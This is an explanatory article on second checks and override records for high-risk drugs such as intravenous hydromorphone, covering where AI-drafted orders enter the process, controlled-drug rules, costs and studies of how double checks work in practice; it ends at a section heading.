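# Double checks and override records for high-risk clinical actions recommended by AI

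## How a high-risk drug reaches a patient and where AI advice enters

In a second check, another person or software verifies a clinical action before anyone carries it out. Hospitals use second checks mostly for drugs with which one mistake can kill, such as insulin, the anticoagulant heparin and intravenous opioids. When a clinician rejects or changes what software proposed, an override record shows the proposal, what the clinician did instead and why. Both practices predate today's AI, but they have a new use because software that learned from data, including language models, has begun to propose drugs and doses for particular patients. Such a proposal, called an AI recommendation, can introduce an error before a pharmacist or nurse handles the drug.

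### High-alert drugs and controlled drugs

A high-alert drug is especially likely to cause serious harm when someone makes an error with it. The best-known list comes from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US safety organisation. According to ISMP's *High-Alert Medications in Acute Care Settings* (2024), errors with these drugs may be no more common than errors with other drugs, but the consequences are worse.

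The law restricts the supply, storage and use of controlled drugs because people can misuse or divert them. The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) sorts these drugs into five schedules based on accepted medical use and potential for abuse, according to DEA's *Drug Scheduling*. Schedule II drugs have medical uses but a high potential for abuse. Examples in DEA's *Controlled Substance Schedules* include the opioids hydromorphone, morphine and fentanyl, and stimulants such as methylphenidate.

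Some drugs are high-alert, some are controlled, and some are both. Insulin and heparin are high-alert but not controlled. Methylphenidate is controlled because people abuse it, which has little to do with how dangerous a single dosing error would be. Hydromorphone is both, so it gets two sets of signatures, which are easy to confuse. When a nurse draws up part of a vial and throws the rest away, a colleague usually witnesses the disposal and signs for it. That signature accounts for the discarded drug but isn't evidence that anyone judged whether the dose was right.

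### From the order to the bedside

Hydromorphone, also sold as Dilaudid, is a strong opioid for severe pain. An injection of it passes through six stages.

| Stage | Who acts | What they compare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prescribing | Physician or other prescriber | Drug and dose with the patient's condition |
| Pharmacist review | Pharmacist | Order with dose guidelines, allergies and other drugs |
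| Dispensing | Pharmacy staff, or a cabinet on the ward | Product with the order |
| Preparation | Nurse or pharmacy staff | Strength and volume with the order |
| Administration | Nurse, with a scanner and sometimes a pump | Patient, product and settings with the order |
| Monitoring | Nurse | Pain, sleepiness and breathing with what the dose should produce |

*Implement strategies to improve dispensing safety* describes the usual arrangement, in which the pharmacy confirms that the dose is within guidelines, the patient is not allergic to the drug and the drug will not interact dangerously with others. A nurse can take the drug from the automated dispensing cabinet, a locked, computer-controlled store on the ward, only after this review. Some smaller hospitals have no pharmacy service at night, so the review there may come after the dose.

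The person preparing an injection converts the dose from milligrams to a volume. The label approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), *Hydromorphone Hydrochloride Injection* (2025), describes a vial with 2 mg in each millilitre. A 2 mg dose is therefore 1 mL and a 0.2 mg dose is 0.1 mL, and neither volume looks unusual in a syringe.

At the bedside, the nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug's package, and software compares both with the order to catch a wrong patient or product. *Adverse Drug Events with HYDROmorphone* (2010), a review of reports that hospitals sent to the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority, describes an incident that scanning could have stopped. An emergency physician ordered morphine 2 mg, but the patient got Dilaudid (hydromorphone) 2 mg, which lay next to the morphine in the drawer. Mix-ups between these two drugs made up 129 of the 185 wrong-drug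 reports.

But the scanner reads the package and can't check how much the nurse draws into the syringe. A nurse who scans the right vial and then draws up 1 mL instead of 0.1 mL gives ten times the intended dose. Scanning also doesn't help if the barcode label is on the wrong product. In another Pennsylvania report, a pharmacist had put a hydromorphone label on a morphine syringe. One nurse received the syringe without noticing the error, and a second noticed it just before connecting the syringe to the patient.

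Many infusion pumps have a different safeguard, a library of drugs with dose limits. A soft limit triggers a warning that the nurse can override, and a hard limit blocks the setting. The limits apply only to the numbers someone enters. In one of the Pennsylvania incidents, the pharmacy sent hydromorphone at 5 mg/mL instead of the standard 1 mg/mL, and the nurse did not reprogram the pump. The pump kept delivering volumes calculated for the weaker solution, so the patient received five times the programmed dose and went into respiratory distress. Every number on the screen could have been within limits. Programming errors, or a failure to change the program, were involved in 57 of the 195 overdoses that arose at administration. Pump limits also do not apply when a nurse pushes a dose by hand from a syringe, which is the usual way to give a single injection of hydromorphone.

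Monitoring is the last step, and it begins after the patient has had the dose. The drug starts to act about 5 minutes after injection into a vein and peaks at about 20. AHRQ PSNet's *Miscalculated Risk* notes in its commentary on an opioid conversion error that sleepiness often precedes slowed breathing. A nurse who watches only the breathing rate may therefore notice the problem late. Staff can still rescue the patient with naloxone, which reverses opioids.

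### Where AI recommendations come in

Software can make recommendations at several points in this path. It may suggest a dose or rate while the prescriber is deciding, or draft the whole order for the prescriber to sign. Order-review software checks an order after it is written and flags problems. During monitoring, a model can issue a deterioration alert when it estimates from vital signs and laboratory results that a patient is getting worse, and a clinician may start, stop or change a drug in response.

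Two of the large US record systems introduced order drafting within days of each other. On 2 February 2026 Oracle (2026) announced software that listens to an appointment and drafts orders from it, including new and refilled prescriptions, for the physician to review and approve. The same week Epic released AI Charting, which also listens to the visit, writes the note and queues up orders. Pennic (2026), in *The "Platform" Squeeze*, covered the launch as a blow to independent sellers of AI note-taking. Becker's Hospital Review's *What Epic is signaling for 2026* described Epic's plans to add real-time suggestions, based on laboratory results and guidelines, while the tool prepares orders. Such suggestions are close to both dose suggestion and order review, although they could equally concern a test or an insurer's approval.

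Both companies describe visits and appointments, which differ from giving an opioid injection on a ward. Oracle's announcement says its software completes an order by evaluating the patient's order history and the physician's favourite orders, which is relevant to wards too. This is sensible for a repeat prescription, but it could also carry an old dose into a new order. Oracle calls the drafts highly accurate, but the announcement gives hours of documentation saved and no error rate.

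A clinician can accept, change or reject a recommendation. Accepting it means ordering what the software proposed. Changing it means ordering something that differs in drug, dose, route or timing, and rejecting it means ordering none of it. Changing and rejecting both count as overrides.

Hospitals also use "override" to mean taking a drug from the dispensing cabinet before a pharmacist has reviewed the order. This cabinet override exists for emergencies and need not involve a recommendation. Becker's Hospital Review's *ISMP urges enhanced safety measures for dispensing cabinets* recounts an example from court documents. The nurse RaDonda Vaught typed "VE" to find Versed, a sedative that the cabinet listed under its generic name, midazolam. When the cabinet did not dispense it, Vaught triggered the override, which opened a larger selection of drugs, searched for "VE" again and took out vecuronium,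 which paralyses muscles. Vaught bypassed a safeguard on access but did not reject any advice. A prescriber who cuts a suggested dose from 2 mg to 0.2 mg does override a recommendation, but the nurse may then get the drug in the normal way, after a pharmacist's review. If a hospital counts both events as "overrides", the total will be hard to interpret.

### The case: hydromorphone 2 mg by vein

In a hypothetical case, software suggests 2 mg of intravenous hydromorphone for a 78-year-old patient who has poor kidney function and does not regularly take opioids. The software copied the 2 mg figure from an old medication list, where it was an oral dose.

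The FDA label, revised in December 2025, gives a usual first intravenous dose of 0.2 to 1 mg every 2 to 3 hours, injected slowly over at least 2 to 3 minutes. Under the label, prescribers should reduce the first dose for elderly or debilitated patients, possibly to 0.2 mg. They should start patients with poor kidney function on one-fourth to one-half of the usual dose, depending on the degree of impairment. The kidney adjustment alone gives a range of 0.05 to 0.5 mg. The label has no formula for combining it with the reduction for age, so the exact dose is a matter of judgement. The suggested 2 mg is twice the top of the usual range, at least four times the kidney-adjusted dose, and ten times the 0.2 mg that the label mentions for elderly patients.

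The dose adjustment for kidney impairment is based on measured differences in exposure to the drug. After a single dose by mouth, people with moderate impairment had about twice the exposure of people with normal kidneys, and people with severe impairment had about four times. People with severe impairment also cleared the drug more slowly. If they were given a repeat injection after two or three hours, more of the previous one would therefore remain in the body than the prescriber might expect.

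Two milligrams is an ordinary dose by mouth but can be dangerous by vein, because much less of a swallowed dose reaches the bloodstream. Fast Facts' *Calculating Opioid Dose Conversions* (2026), a guide for palliative care clinicians, treats 2 mg injected as equal to 5 mg by mouth. At that ratio, the old oral dose of 2 mg corresponds to about 0.8 mg by vein. The guide warns that such tables are rough and that the ratio may differ when converting from vein to mouth rather than mouth to vein. The American Academy of Hospice and Palliative Medicine is adopting an updated table in its publications from 2026. Newport explains in *AAHPM Publications to adopt updated, evidence-based Opioid Equianalgesic Table* that it is doing so because clinicians trained in the 1990s and early 2000s had memorised ratios based largely on short, single-dose studies.

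Even the correctly converted dose, 0.8 mg, would have been wrong for this patient. Conversion is for patients who are currently taking an opioid and are tolerant to it, and this patient is not. The dose is also still above the kidney-adjusted range. Besides its error about the route, the software treated a past prescription as a current one.

A hydromorphone dose also looks small in milligrams. *Adverse Drug Events with HYDROmorphone* cites Chang and colleagues, who observed that emergency physicians and nurses hesitated to give 7 to 10 mg of morphine by vein but readily gave 1 to 1.5 mg of hydromorphone, which is roughly as strong. By the Fast Facts ratio, 2 mg of hydromorphone by vein equals 10 mg of morphine by vein. The product label once gave a starting dose of 1 to 2 mg by vein for patients new to opioids, as quoted in the Pennsylvania review in 2010, so a clinician or a model relying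 on text from that time would find support for a 2 mg dose.

A case very similar to the invented one has happened without any AI. In one Pennsylvania report, a physician ordered ".2 mg" of intravenous Dilaudid, with no zero before the decimal point, which was hard to see. Staff called the covering physician, who asked what patients usually get. The nurse answered 2 mg, the physician confirmed that dose, and the nurse gave it. The patient developed severe respiratory depression.

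### Checking against the order and checking the order

Suppose the prescriber accepts the software's suggestion. The order now reads hydromorphone 2 mg by vein. The nurse takes hydromorphone from the cabinet, and the scanner matches the vial and the wristband to the order. The syringe contains 1 mL. A colleague compares the order, vial and syringe and correctly finds that they agree. The patient is about to receive a possibly fatal dose, although nobody at the bedside has made a mistake.

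A check against the order assumes the order is correct and compares the patient's identity, the product, the amount and the route with it, whereas a check of the order compares the order itself with the patient. Here that means looking at age, kidney function, current opioid use and other sedating drugs, so the checker needs the chart and the label as well as the vial. The Pennsylvania review recommends an independent double check, in which two people verify the same items separately, before every intravenous injection of hydromorphone. If those items are only the drug, dose and syringe, both people will pass the 2 mg dose, even working separately, because neither compares the order with the patient.

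After prescribing, pharmacist review is the only routine stage whose purpose is to check the order. Whether it catches an unsafe dose depends on what the pharmacist compares the dose with. A general adult dose limit may well allow 2 mg, since patients who are used to opioids can need that much, but this patient's kidney result would rule it out. Nurses can make the same comparison. Virtua, a New Jersey hospital system, tells staff who prescribe, verify or give the drug to consider whether the patient is new to opioids, takes other sedating drugs or is elderly.

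The check against the order is still needed. Of 287 hydromorphone overdose reports in Pennsylvania from January 2008 to October 2009, 195 arose at administration, 54 at prescribing and 19 at dispensing. By those figures, most overdoses happen after a sound order. But the figures probably understate bad orders, because staff who carry out a bad order as written may see no error to report. The reviewers found signs of this in a separate set of 937 reports from 2004 to 2009, which hospitals had filed as adverse drug reactions, a category meant for unpreventable harm. Of the 449 that described sedation or breathing trouble, the reviewers judged 292 preventable, 205 of them because of an inappropriate dose alone. They worked from short narratives and used their own thresholds, one of which counted 1 mg or more as inappropriate for an elderly patient new to opioids.

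A bad order can go ahead even after someone questions it. One Pennsylvania nurse questioned a patient-controlled pump order for 1 mg of Dilaudid every 15 minutes, when the usual dose was 0.1 to 0.2 mg. The prescriber insisted, the director of anaesthesia left the order unchanged, and the patient became difficult to rouse. In the 2 mg hydromorphone case, a checker could show the prescriber the old medication list, which gives that dose as oral, rather than only saying that the dose seems high.

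## Choosing which actions need a second check

Each second check takes a person away from other work, so a hospital has to decide where checks are worth the time. ISMP's *Independent Double Checks* advises against requiring them for every high-alert drug, every vulnerable patient or every risky task. Lack of time comes up repeatedly in studies of failed checks. ISMP expects a few checks at the weakest points to work much better than many everywhere. ISMP (2024) suggests candidates such as chemotherapy, opioid infusions, intravenous insulin and heparin infusions, but each hospital has to work out its own list.

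### Four steps from the error to the safeguard

ISMP wants hospitals to consider how much harm an error could do, exactly what the check should catch, whether a double check is the best way to catch it, and which other safeguards already address the same risk. Starting with the error is easiest because the other answers depend on it.

An instruction to "check the hydromorphone" is too vague, because different errors need different checks. If the nurse draws up 1 mL instead of 0.1 mL, a colleague can catch the mistake by comparing the syringe with the order. But the order itself may be wrong, for example because the dose is too high for the patient's kidneys. To catch that, someone needs the kidney result and the dosing guidance, preferably before the nurse takes out the drug.

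The next step is to estimate how often errors occur with each action and how much harm they could cause. A hospital can use its own incident reports, published reports from elsewhere, and failure mode and effects analysis, in which a team goes through a process step by step and asks what could go wrong, how often and how badly. Incident reports alone underestimate frequency because staff can report only the errors they notice. An action may still need a second check if errors are rare but likely to kill the patient.

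Then the hospital lists the safeguards it already has. ISMP gives the example of a cancer ward where nurses recalculate each patient's body surface area, which determines the chemotherapy dose. The prescriber and the record system have already calculated it, a nurse practitioner has confirmed it, and several pharmacists have double-checked it. But nobody verifies that the order is for the right cycle and day of treatment. Checking the cycle and day instead, preferably in the pharmacy, would do more good than another calculation.

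A safeguard belongs on this list only if it works in practice. The Becker's Hospital Review article *15 hospital best practices for medication safety* reports that ISMP now urges hospitals to test their barcode scanning and remove "proxy" scans, in which staff scan a stand-in barcode instead of the one on the product. A ward that relies on proxy scans has less protection than its scanning rate suggests.

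Finally, the hospital chooses which safeguard to use. In January 2026 ISMP ranked safeguards by how little they depend on people being careful. Hard stops (software blocks that users cannot pass until they meet a condition), physical barriers and barcode scanning rank high. Independent double checks, alerts and checklists rank in the middle, and policies and training rank at the bottom. The ranking comes from human-factors engineering, and ISMP gives no error rates for the three levels, so it is a guide to what to try first.

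Redesign can make a check unnecessary. Vincristine, a cancer drug given into a vein, is usually fatal if injected into the spinal fluid. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) counts more than 130 such cases worldwide and recommends supplying the drug in a small infusion bag, which holds too much fluid for a spinal injection. ISMP knows of no accidental spinal injection from a bag. For methotrexate, which patients with arthritis take weekly and some cancer patients take daily, ISMP recommends a hard stop that blocks every daily order until the prescriber confirms a suitable cancer diagnosis.

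ISMP considers a barcode scan more reliable than a person for confirming the drug, dose and patient at the bedside. But a person may be the best safeguard against wrong pump settings or mixed-up infusion lines. For hydromorphone, a scanner is therefore the better check for the wrong vial, and a colleague is the better check for the wrong volume in the syringe. If the pharmacy can supply the small dose in a prefilled syringe, nobody on the ward has to measure it. Catching the unsafe 2 mg order requires a pharmacist or a dose limit adjusted for kidney function.

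The cause of an error also affects whether a second person will notice it. If one person miscalculates a dose, a colleague who calculates it separately is unlikely to make the same mistake. But a confusing label or unclear display can mislead both people, and ISMP warns that even independent double checks often miss such errors. A wrong AI recommendation can probably mislead both checkers in the same way, because they see the same figure on the screen.

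### Extra questions when software recommends the action

A hospital should first ask whether the software can act by itself or only recommend actions. ISMP recommends connecting infusion pumps to the record system, which prevents typing errors by sending the ordered settings straight to the pump, where a practitioner verifies them and starts the infusion. But if the order began as an AI draft, a wrong rate could reach the pump without anyone having typed or calculated it, so the prescriber needs to check the order carefully before approving it. If the software can change a rate by itself, a person may have no chance to check each change, so the hospital would need hard limits on what the software can do and an alarm when it reaches them.

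The choice also depends on whether the clinician can see and test the basis of the recommendation. In the hydromorphone case, if the screen showed the old entry, "2 mg by mouth", a checker could spot the wrong route within seconds. If it showed only "2 mg", the checker would have to work out a dose from the label and the chart, which takes longer and requires someone qualified. If the ward cannot spare that person, it should not use the recommendation for this drug.

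Software may give reliable recommendations on average but poor ones for patients unlike those it was tested on. If the developer tested mostly younger adults with healthy kidneys, the results are weak evidence of how well the software works for a 78-year-old with kidney disease. A hospital can require a second check whenever a patient's age, kidney function or opioid use falls outside the tested range. If the developer does not disclose that range, it is safest to treat the patient as outside it.

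When the check has to happen depends partly on whether the action can be reversed. Nobody can undo a spinal injection of vincristine, so all the protection has to come before the injection. Naloxone can reverse the effects of hydromorphone, but only if someone notices the slow breathing in time. Close monitoring therefore provides part of the protection for a patient given an opioid on a well-staffed unit, but much less on a busy ward at night.

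Software can also change how often an error occurs, so error rates measured before its introduction may no longer apply. A nurse's slip usually affects one dose, but software that copies oral doses into intravenous orders can repeat the mistake for every patient with a similar medication list.

### Two reasons to witness a controlled drug

Controlled drugs often get a second signature whatever the answers to these questions. In *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines*, Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson (2026) examined the policies of 82 English hospital trusts, the public bodies that run NHS hospitals. All 82 required a double check for at least some controlled drugs. Hospitals use these checks to catch errors and to prevent diversion, in which someone steals the drug to use or sell.

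To prevent diversion, a witness has to track how much of the drug was in stock, how much the nurse took out, how much the patient received and how much was wasted. Under RDaSH's *Administration of CDs* (2024), a procedure for a hospice in northern England, a second person helps check the stock against the last entry in the register. To catch a wrong dose, the witness needs to see the order, the calculation and the syringe, and also the chart if the order itself may be wrong. HCPA's *Controlled Drugs Webinar* (2023), training for care homes, describes the witness as a way to reduce errors and recommends that the witness watch the whole administration.

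Suppose a hospital requires a witness only for discarding leftover drug, and a hydromorphone vial contains 2 mg. A nurse who gives the correct 0.2 mg must call a colleague to witness the disposal of the remaining 1.8 mg. But if the nurse gives the whole vial, a dangerous dose, there is nothing to discard, so no witness comes and the stock count still balances. A hospital that wants to check both the stock count and the dose should record the two checks separately.

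### What the law requires and what hospitals add

US federal rules on controlled drugs are in Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. In England, the main text is *The Misuse of Drugs Regulations 2001*. Its Regulation 19, *Record-keeping requirements in respect of drugs in Schedules 1 and 2*, covers registers.

| Step | US federal rules | English rules | Usually local policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
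| Signing | Prescriber dates and signs a prescription on the day of issue | A doctor or other listed professional issues and signs the prescription | Any second signature on an inpatient order |
| Records | Name or initials of the person who dispensed or gave the drug | Register of all amounts obtained and supplied, in a bound book or approved computer system | Ward register and routine stock counts |
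| Giving the dose | No general rule for a second person | No heading in the register for a second person | Witness or double check |
| Waste | Two employees witness on-site destruction of stock | Authorised witness for destruction of stock | Witness for the rest of an opened vial |

Under the US definition, an order for a drug that staff will give immediately to an inpatient is not a prescription, so the signing rules apply less directly on a hospital ward. The hydromorphone order still has to come from an authorised practitioner. For prescriptions, an assistant may prepare the text, but the prescriber signs it and is responsible if it does not meet the rules. English prescriptions carry more detail. BSMHFT's *Controlled Drugs Policy Flashcard 1* (2023), a Birmingham mental health trust's summary for staff, lists items including the dose, form and strength, and the total quantity in both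 words and figures. The prescription is valid for 28 days. Software could fill in all of this, but the English definition covers only prescriptions that human professionals issue.

The senior nurse in charge of a ward does not have to keep the register described in regulation 19, so wards that keep one do so for another reason, usually hospital policy. For those who must keep the register, the required headings cover dates, names, quantities and proof of identity, but not a witness or whether the dose suited the patient. Hospitals may add this information.

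People in this field disagree about whether the law requires double-checking. *A national survey of inpatient medication systems in English NHS hospitals* left controlled drugs out of its question on double-checking, on the assumption that UK law requires a double check for them. Halligan and colleagues cite nursing bodies that recognise no regulatory requirement to double-check, except for drugs that need complex calculations. The text of regulation 19 fits the second view better. A hospital that believes the law requires a second signature should find the relevant provision before designing a check around it.

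In 2014 the DEA told US practitioners that the rule on destroying stock of controlled drugs did not cover drug left in a vial or syringe after a dose, although it strongly encouraged them to guard against diversion. State rules and hospital policies often require a witness when leftover drug is discarded. In England, *The safer management of controlled drugs*, from the care regulator CQC, explains that a hospital's accountable officer for controlled drugs can appoint the authorised witness for destruction. CQC also notes that nobody has published an estimate of what diversion costs the UK each year, so it is hard to weigh the benefit of witnessing as a guard against diversion against the staff time it takes.

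### How far English hospitals differ

Double-checking policies vary widely even within one country's health service. *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration* (Furniss, Lyons and colleagues, 2018) compared policy and practice at 16 English trusts. Two trusts let one nurse check intravenous drugs alone, except for controlled drugs and certain high-risk drugs or situations. Another required a double check at every stage from cupboard to bedside, which its staff admitted was not always practical. Only one trust had a detailed appendix on what an independent double check involved.

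Under the policy at one of the 16 trusts, the second signature was meant to confirm the patient, the drug and the pump settings. The nurses in the focus group thought it confirmed only the contents of the bag or syringe. A wrong pump setting could have been missed despite both signatures, because nobody had made clear which errors the second person should check for.

Trained observers at these trusts found that 961 of 2,008 infusions (47.9%) departed from local policy, and the rate ranged from 9.9% to 100% across trusts. Most departures involved labels and paperwork, and the observers did not systematically count missed double checks. The rate also depends on how strict the local policy is. The trust with the most detailed labelling rules had one of the highest rates, at 93%, but this doesn't mean its patients were in more danger.

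Halligan and colleagues found similar variety in more recent policies. Of the 82 trusts, 77% required double checks for intravenous drugs, 78% for children's doses and 59% for chemotherapy or other cell-killing drugs. Also, 78% required them for "complex" calculations, but this figure is hard to interpret because few policies defined the term. Only 26% gave any detail on how to do the check or why it should be independent.

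The authors suspect that policies grow in response to local incidents. After an error with an intravenous fluid, for example, a trust might add fluids to its list of items that need a double check. Removing an item is harder because, according to ISMP, staff tend to regard the current number of checks as exactly right. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a systematic review, recommends basing the list on risk and reconsidering checks that evidence shows are ineffective.

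### A survey that seems to favour checking everything

One recent result appears to contradict ISMP's advice to be selective. In *Medical error in neonatal units*, Massenzi, Parladori and colleagues (2026) surveyed 117 Italian units that care for newborns, and 89 replied. Of the 35 units that double-checked the preparation of high-alert drugs only, 24 reported five or more medication errors a year, compared with 8 of the 30 units that double-checked every preparation. The odds of reporting that many errors were six times as high in the units that checked only high-alert drugs (odds ratio 6.00, 95% confidence interval 2.11 to 18.6).

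The association between checking fewer drugs and having more errors may not be causal. The survey counted errors that units reported, so a unit that looks harder for errors or reports them more openly will have a higher count for the same quality of care. Units with electronic error reporting had 4.75 times the odds of being in the high-error group, and units that allowed anonymous reports had 3.11 times the odds. Neither practice is likely to cause medication errors. Northern units had 14.5 times the odds of units in the south and islands, and the analysis of double checks did not adjust for region or reporting system. Units with many errors may also have introduced double checks for high-alert drugs because of those errors.

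The results from units that did no preparation check are another reason to doubt that checking everything prevented errors. Nine of these 24 units were in the high-error group, a much smaller share than among units that checked only high-alert drugs, and their odds of being in that group did not differ significantly from those of units that checked everything. If checking everything prevented errors, the units with no check should have done worst. Massenzi and colleagues suggest at one point that checking only high-alert drugs was better at detecting errors. The error counts were also estimates, because most units had no annual error report and staff were recalling 2020 in 2022 or 2023.

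Observers who directly watch doses being given would avoid much of this problem. ISRCTN's *Safe administration of medicines intervention* (2026) describes a study that will count observed errors at three NHS trusts before and after wards reduce routine double-checking. The study runs from September 2026 to April 2028. It is a small, non-randomised feasibility study meant to prepare for a larger trial.

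### What a check costs for each harm it prevents

Until there is better evidence, a hospital can do this calculation with its own figures. The following example assumes three invented numbers: 10,000 doses a year, an error in 2% of them, and harm from 5% of those errors if nobody catches them. It also uses two numbers from research. Each check took 6.4 minutes in observations at an Australian children's hospital, and *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection?* (2026), a simulation trial, found that double-checking increased detection by 11.4 percentage points.

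There would be 200 errors a year, 10 of them harmful. Raising detection by 11.4 percentage points would prevent about 1.1 harms a year. The 10,000 checks would take 6.4 minutes each, or about 1,070 hours in total, which is roughly 940 hours for each harm prevented. Halligan and colleagues cite a cost estimate for the Australian hospital that works out at about £27 per nurse hour. At that rate, preventing one harm would cost about £25,000.

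The harm rate makes a large difference:

| Share of errors that cause harm | Harms prevented a year | Hours per harm prevented | Cost per harm prevented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.2 | 4,680 | £125,000 |
| 5% | 1.1 | 940 | £25,000 |
| 20% | 4.6 | 230 | £6,300 |
| 50% | 11.4 | 94 | £2,500 |

Whether the check is worthwhile depends on how much the hospital would spend to prevent one harm. If the limit is £10,000, the check is worthwhile when at least about 12.5% of errors are harmful. If the limit is £50,000, that threshold falls to 2.5%. A hospital would presumably spend far more to prevent a death than to prevent a few hours of drowsiness, so it should do the calculation separately for severe harm. The same check can therefore be worthwhile for intravenous hydromorphone but not for a drug with a wide safety margin.

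The result depends just as much on the detection figure. ISMP cites studies in which double checks found up to 95% of errors, but these include many errors that one careful person would have caught anyway. Using 95% as the gain, which would reduce the time to about 110 hours per harm, would therefore overstate the benefit of the second check. The example also leaves out harm from delay, which Halligan and colleagues report for critical medicines.

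For bad orders such as the 2 mg dose, the gain is zero if the second nurse only checks against the order.

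## Carrying out an independent check by a second person

The gain of 11.4 percentage points in that calculation came from a simulation in which nurses checked separately. On real wards most second checks are primed, meaning the first person tells or shows the second what to expect. ISMP gives the example of a nurse who holds up a syringe and a vial and says, "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?" The colleague now expects 5 units and may well see 5 even if the syringe holds 50. A medication safety officer surveyed by Halligan and colleagues suspected that nurses often ask "can you check this morphine?" when they should ask "what is this?" The second question doesn't contain the answer, so the colleague has to read the label.

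### The procedure

Suppose the prescriber has corrected the 78-year-old's order to hydromorphone 0.2 mg by vein. An independent double check could then go as follows.

1. The first nurse asks a colleague for a check and names only the patient.
2. The second nurse opens the order under a separate login and reads the drug, dose, route and time. The second nurse also looks up allergies, kidney function and other sedating drugs, because the order itself may be wrong.
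3. Each nurse calculates the volume alone and writes it down. Here 0.2 mg divided by 2 mg/mL gives 0.1 mL.
4. The second nurse reads the vial, which has to stay with the syringe, and notes the drug, strength, expiry date and volume drawn up. For an infusion, the second nurse also reads the pump settings and traces the line to the patient.
5. At the bedside, each nurse compares the name and date of birth on the wristband with the order.
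6. Only now do the nurses compare results. If everything matches, both sign and the first nurse gives the dose.
7. If anything differs, the dose waits while both nurses start again from the order. If they still disagree, or either of them doubts the order, they call the pharmacist or the prescriber.

The last step needs a firm rule because people give way to each other. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, tested emergency and intensive care nurses in a simulation. In some pairs, the first nurse voiced a concern and the second wrongly reassured them or hurried them along. Seniority therefore shouldn't settle a disagreement. If a junior nurse calculates 0.1 mL and a senior colleague has drawn up 1 mL, the rule should stop the dose even if neither has persuaded the other.

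The second person must also be able to carry out the check. ISMP Canada prefers a regulated health professional who can review the order accurately and, if the dose needs verifying, complete the calculation without help. A colleague who can only confirm that two labels match may be an adequate witness for stock but can't do steps 2 and 3.

Written prompts help if they are specific. ISMP cites a simulation in which a second nurse used a checklist to look for wrong-patient errors. Nurses found 80% of the errors when the checklist prompted them to verify the patient's identifiers, but only 15% when it did not. "Compare the date of birth on the wristband with the order" is therefore a better instruction than "check the patient".

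Separate access to the order is probably the hardest part to arrange. Sutherland, Phipps and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, observed three children's wards in northern England. On one, a computer on a trolley took up the space of one person in the medicines room, so the room was overcrowded when two nurses worked there. One safety officer in the English survey reported that nurses felt unable to support a compulsory second check because logging in would take too long. If two nurses share one screen, the second will usually see what the first has entered. If that screen also shows a dose recommended by software, both nurses see an answer before they calculate, which leaves them open to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

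### What nurses do in practice

In 2016 trained observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses. The hospital's policy set out the independent check step by step, with a flow chart, and required a check for 3,563 of these doses. Nurses did 36 of the required checks independently (1.0%), primed 3,296 (92.5%), and skipped or did not complete 231 (6.5%). The observers classed a check as primed if any step was primed, so some of the 3,296 may have been mostly independent.

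The required checks made no measurable difference. Nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 per 100 without a complete one. After adjustment, the odds ratio for an error was 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), so the checks could have usefully reduced errors or modestly increased them. The potential severity of the errors did not differ significantly either. The error rates include any departure from the order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, so they don't measure how often doses were dangerous.

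In *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, Westbrook (2026) argues for ending mandatory double-checking, drawing on this study, which Westbrook led. Westbrook sees the result as confirming ISMP's warning that a primed colleague sees what they expect to see. That could explain the result, but so could two hurried nurses barely looking. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to test whether independent checking works.

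The results were better when nurses chose to check. Policy left the check optional for 1,577 doses, and nurses did it for 416 of them. They made 29 errors per 100 doses with a check and 37 without, and the adjusted odds of an error were 29% lower with a check (odds ratio 0.71, 95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.95). Wrong-dose errors accounted for most of the difference.

One explanation is that a nurse who asks for an optional check has a particular doubt, which gives the colleague a specific question to answer. Nurses with less than two years' experience asked more often, which fits this. But the doses that got a check may also have been safer from the start. Nurses asked more often when they weren't multitasking, and a nurse with time to ask also has time to prepare the dose carefully. The analysis adjusted for 13 characteristics of the patients, nurses and circumstances, but it couldn't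 adjust for how carefully a nurse prepared a particular dose. Nearly all the optional checks were primed too, so independence can't explain the benefit. The drugs were mostly low-risk, such as creams, vitamins and oral antibiotics, so the result may not apply to intravenous opioids.

Double checks of opioids can be very incomplete. *Opioid Room of Horrors* (Hannou, Nicorici and colleagues, 2025) reports a training exercise with 86 pairs of staff from a geriatric department in Lausanne. The department required an independent double check for every opioid. Each pair had to give oral morphine to a mannequin in a room where the trainers had hidden four errors and four hazards, all based on real incidents. Two assessors scored the double check on seven items. The median pair completed one item, and at least a quarter of the pairs completed none.

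| Item in the double check | Pairs who did it |
| --- | --- |
| Dose | 48% |
| Drug | 30% |
| Speaking clearly and aloud | 30% |
| Looking at the original prescription and the drug used | 29% |
| Patient's identity | 24% |
| Time | 12% |
| Route | 9% |

The pairs did better on the whole task than on the check. They found or avoided a median of six of the eight errors and hazards, and 95% drew up the right volume. But 40% missed that the wristband belonged to someone else, and 45% missed a recorded opioid allergy. Six pairs (7%) injected a drug that the order said to give by mouth, an error that checking the route could have caught. The exercise had no comparison group, and the staff knew assessors were watching, so it can't show how much a complete check would have helped. "Speaking aloud" also needs care as a criterion, because its effect depends on who speaks. The check can remain independent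 if the second nurse reads the label aloud while the first stays silent, but if the first nurse reads it aloud, the second is primed.

Much of this failure comes from working conditions. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a review of 14 studies, found that nurses skip or shorten checks because of interruptions, heavy workload, crowded medication rooms and the lack of a second nurse. They also skip checks that seem unnecessary. Four of the studies tried to improve adherence with reminders, training, feedback or barcode-based audits. Adherence generally rose, but the evaluations were limited, and nurses may complete more forms without doing more independent checks.

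In *Human factors design*, Murphy, Miller and colleagues report that a nurse observed 36 high-alert doses at Boston Children's Hospital. An independent check took 8 minutes on average, with up to seven disruptions. The team then gave nurses on one surgical unit a lanyard that lights up during a check as a signal to stay away. In 12 observed checks, the average time fell by 2 minutes and interruptions fell by 0.9 per check. Twelve checks are too few to be confident of the size of the effect, and the team did not measure errors.

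### The randomised simulation trial

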